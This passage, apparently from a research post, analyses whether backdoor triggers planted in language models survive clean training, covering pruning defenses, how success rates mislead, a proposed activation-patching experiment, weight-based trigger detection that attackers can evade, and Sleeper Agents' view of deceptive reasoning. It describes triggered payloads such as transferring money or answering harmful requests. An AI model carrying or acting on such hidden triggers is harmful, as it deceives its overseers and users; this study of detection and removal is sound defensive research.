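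- The 30-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues solved 33.7 percent of 300 bug-fixing tasks before planting and 6.7 percent afterwards. The two smaller models solved none before planting and 2.7 and 4.3 percent afterwards.

Checking for the trigger probably didn't cause the drop from 101 tasks to 20 in the last example. To plant the trigger, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on pairs of examples, and half of the examples were ordinary bug fixes. That training taught the small models something useful and seems to have damaged the large one, whatever effect the trigger had. Souly and colleagues had a better comparison for their Llama model, because they also fine-tuned a copy without triggered examples. On an easy science test, the original model scored 95 percent, the copy 50 percent and the model with the trigger 75 percent. The trigger itself can hardly have made the model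 better at science, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the triggered examples made the training data more varied.

None of these studies could distinguish a check's effect on performance from zero. On a test with 1,000 questions and scores near 50 percent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Reducing that to 0.01 points would take about 50 million questions. Loss on ordinary text is a more sensitive measure. If the losses of two nearly identical models differ by about 0.1 on a typical token, averaging over a billion tokens gives a standard error of about 0.000003, which is just precise enough to detect the largest leakage estimated for the one-unit SiLU check, 0.000007 per token.

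However, two training runs that differ only in data order also end with slightly different losses, and this variation is probably much larger. A study would therefore need many pairs of runs, with and without the trigger. Both runs in a pair would also need the same amount of ordinary text, since triggered examples otherwise replace clean ones.

Always checking for a trigger could also cause false firings, and the published counts give only a loose upper bound on how often this happens. Zhan and colleagues found none on 100 ordinary inputs at any point during reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence only against rates above about 3 percent. A check that fired falsely on one input in a thousand would usually pass this test, but a long training run would correct it many times.

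### Pruning silent units

Pruning silent units removed or weakened the triggers that Liu and colleagues planted in 2018, at least when the trigger had units of its own. It was less effective in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which tested language models that search for information and answer questions. Pruning 30 percent and then fine-tuning for 5 to 30 passes through clean data didn't consistently restore good answers on triggered inputs, and a large gap between clean and triggered inputs remained throughout. Triggers like Gaperon's, which share attention heads with ordinary language processing, would probably also be hard to remove this way.

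Researchers have had more success when they first look for the parts of the model that produce the triggered behavior. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which switching off about 3 percent of a model's attention heads could suppress that behavior. But researchers generally need to know the trigger or have examples of the payload to find such heads, while pruning silent units requires only clean data.

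*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined how precise the check is in two chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, that had been trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Other trigger words also worked, as did triggers in other positions in the prompt. Inside the models, harmful requests with a trigger looked much like harmless ones. The models had apparently learned to check for something broader than the planted word. Ordinary training should affect such a broad check more easily, because more ordinary inputs come close to firing it. But the payload does nothing on a harmless request, so false firings on those requests would have little effect on the loss.

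### What a falling success rate can mean

The removal argument concerns the check for the trigger, but the attack success rate measures only how often the payload appears. That rate can fall because the check weakened, the payload weakened, or ordinary training changed other parts of the network that both rely on.

Further training may often degrade the payload before the check. A command to send a file might take 30 tokens, all of which have to be right. If the model produces each token with a probability of 0.999, the command succeeds 97 percent of the time. At 0.95 per token, it succeeds 21 percent of the time, even if the check still fires perfectly. Gibberish doesn't have this weakness, because any nonsense counts as success. The same check could therefore appear to fade at very different speeds depending on the payload.

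Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment that acted almost entirely on the payload. They took their Pythia model with the German trigger and trained it to answer German questions in English. The trigger's success rate fell to almost zero in 250 steps. The model may still have detected the trigger, since its three Latin-sounding words never appeared in this training.

Changes elsewhere in the network can also weaken the behavior. Let s be the amount by which the trigger raises the payload's score. One small step of plain gradient descent on clean data changes s by about

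−η × (∇s · ∇L)

where the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A silent ReLU unit adds nothing to this sum, because its part of ∇L is zero. All the change in s comes from weights that ordinary inputs also use. The sum can be positive or negative, and training doesn't hold s in place, so s drifts. The features that feed the check can turn, or the output layers can change how they read the payload's signal. Neither change would be a gradient against the check, which is what the removal argument needs.

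Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, come closest to measuring the check and the payload separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a set phrase when it recognized a trigger and then carry out a harmful action, such as transferring money, so that they could count recognition and action separately. They then planted a second, known trigger and trained the model to behave well when it appeared, hoping this would also remove the first trigger.

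In one version of this training, the model had to name the known trigger, refuse the harmful action and finish the user's task. The harmful action disappeared, while all three models tested recognized the trigger every time. Training can therefore remove a payload without removing its check, but the check might not survive training on clean data, since this training rewarded the model for naming the trigger.

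After the researchers planted the second trigger, the first one sometimes set off the second one's harmful action. This happened mostly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, and so shared a recognition phrase. In these cases, the model still checked for the first trigger, but the original action's low success rate would have suggested that the backdoor was gone.

Huang and colleagues also estimated which words each layer's activations make more likely. In one model, the trigger was an internet address from a certain range. On an ordinary address, words related to the trigger were prominent until the last layer, even though the model answered normally. So the check affected the activations even on ordinary addresses, and clean training that included such addresses could have changed the check. After the researchers restored normal answers on the trigger, traces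 of these words remained in the middle layers. These examples come from a few inputs, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

A model can also change internally before its behavior does. Bouger and colleagues measured how close a model's internal changes came to those that remove a given trigger. The trigger's success rate stayed high until the changes were close enough, then fell sharply. A trigger that still works every time may therefore be near the point of failing.

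### Reading the check and the payload separately

An experiment could separate these explanations by dividing the network into the layers that build the features, the layers that combine them into a check, and the layers that carry out the payload. Activation patching, which located the trigger's heads in Gaperon, can find the boundaries. The researchers would save one copy of the model right after planting the trigger and more copies at intervals during clean training.

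They would then run the first copy on a triggered input and copy some of its activations into a later copy that reads the same input. If they copy the activations just before the check, the later copy uses its own check and payload on the original features. If they copy them just after the check, the later copy uses only its own payload. The results would distinguish three kinds of change:

| What clean training weakened | Copying before the check | Copying after the check |
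|---|---|---|
| Features that feed the check | payload returns | payload returns |
| The check's own weights | payload stays weak | payload returns |
| The payload | payload stays weak | payload stays weak |

Ordinary training could also change how the later layers process every activation, so that they can no longer use copied ones. Copying activations on inputs without the trigger would test for this, because predictions on those inputs should hardly change if the later layers can still use the copies.

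Each model would need two clean training runs, one with weight decay and one without. If weight decay removes the check, the check's signal should shrink faster in the run with weight decay. If the signal shrinks equally fast in both, the loss or drift is responsible. With the earlier settings, the expected difference after 3,000 steps is only 6 to 10 percent of the effect. In the example with a score of 10 against a preference of 5, a 6 percent reduction lowers the success rate from 99.3 to 98.8 percent. A test with 100 inputs couldn't detect that, so the experiment would have to record the scores as well as the success rate, or run for tens of thousands of steps.

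One published experiment, in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), varied weight decay during clean fine-tuning but measured only behavior. The trigger survived at the two lower learning rates regardless of weight decay, and at the highest rate more weight decay didn't always remove more of it.

Some trigger checks may be detectable from a model's weights, without running the model. Khilar compared a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted reference, ranked every token by how strongly the weight change pointed to it, and used a set of clean fine-tuned models to judge which scores were unusual. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens in most experiments, and the top-ranked token was often part of the trigger phrase. Applying this method to the saved copies could show whether the phrase fades from the weights before or after the behavior disappears. The method works only for triggers that consist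 of particular tokens, and Khilar found that someone who knows the method can hide a trigger from it.

A classifier that reads the activations could probably detect the trigger phrase even in a model without a backdoor, because a language model represents many words whether or not they trigger anything. The classifier would therefore also have to be tested on a model without a backdoor, and only the difference between the two results would measure the check for the trigger.

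### Triggers learned from examples

The models learned all these triggers from examples in which the trigger appeared and the payload was the right answer, whereas a behavior that nobody intended would have no such examples. The data usually also included ordinary examples that taught the model when not to produce the payload. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), every prompt began with a tag for either a normal answer or the payload, and 500 of the 10,500 training examples carried the payload tag. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) mixed examples of bad behavior that contained a trigger with clean examples that didn't, and the resulting model misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

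The training that plants a trigger gives the check for it a consistent gradient, a wide margin and a payload that works almost every time. A behavior that never appeared in training would have had none of these, so it might start out weaker and fade sooner. But a trigger learned in a few dozen steps at the end of training may also be unusually fragile. Kandpal and colleagues removed theirs in 500 steps, from models pretrained for about 400,000 steps.

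In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues thought it implausible that gradient descent would naturally produce a hidden behavior completely separate from the model's performance in training. They considered it more plausible that training would produce deceptive reasoning if that reasoning caused the good performance. Clean training would then keep rewarding most of the computation behind the hidden behavior, whereas it stops rewarding the connection between a planted phrase and its payload once the triggered examples run out.
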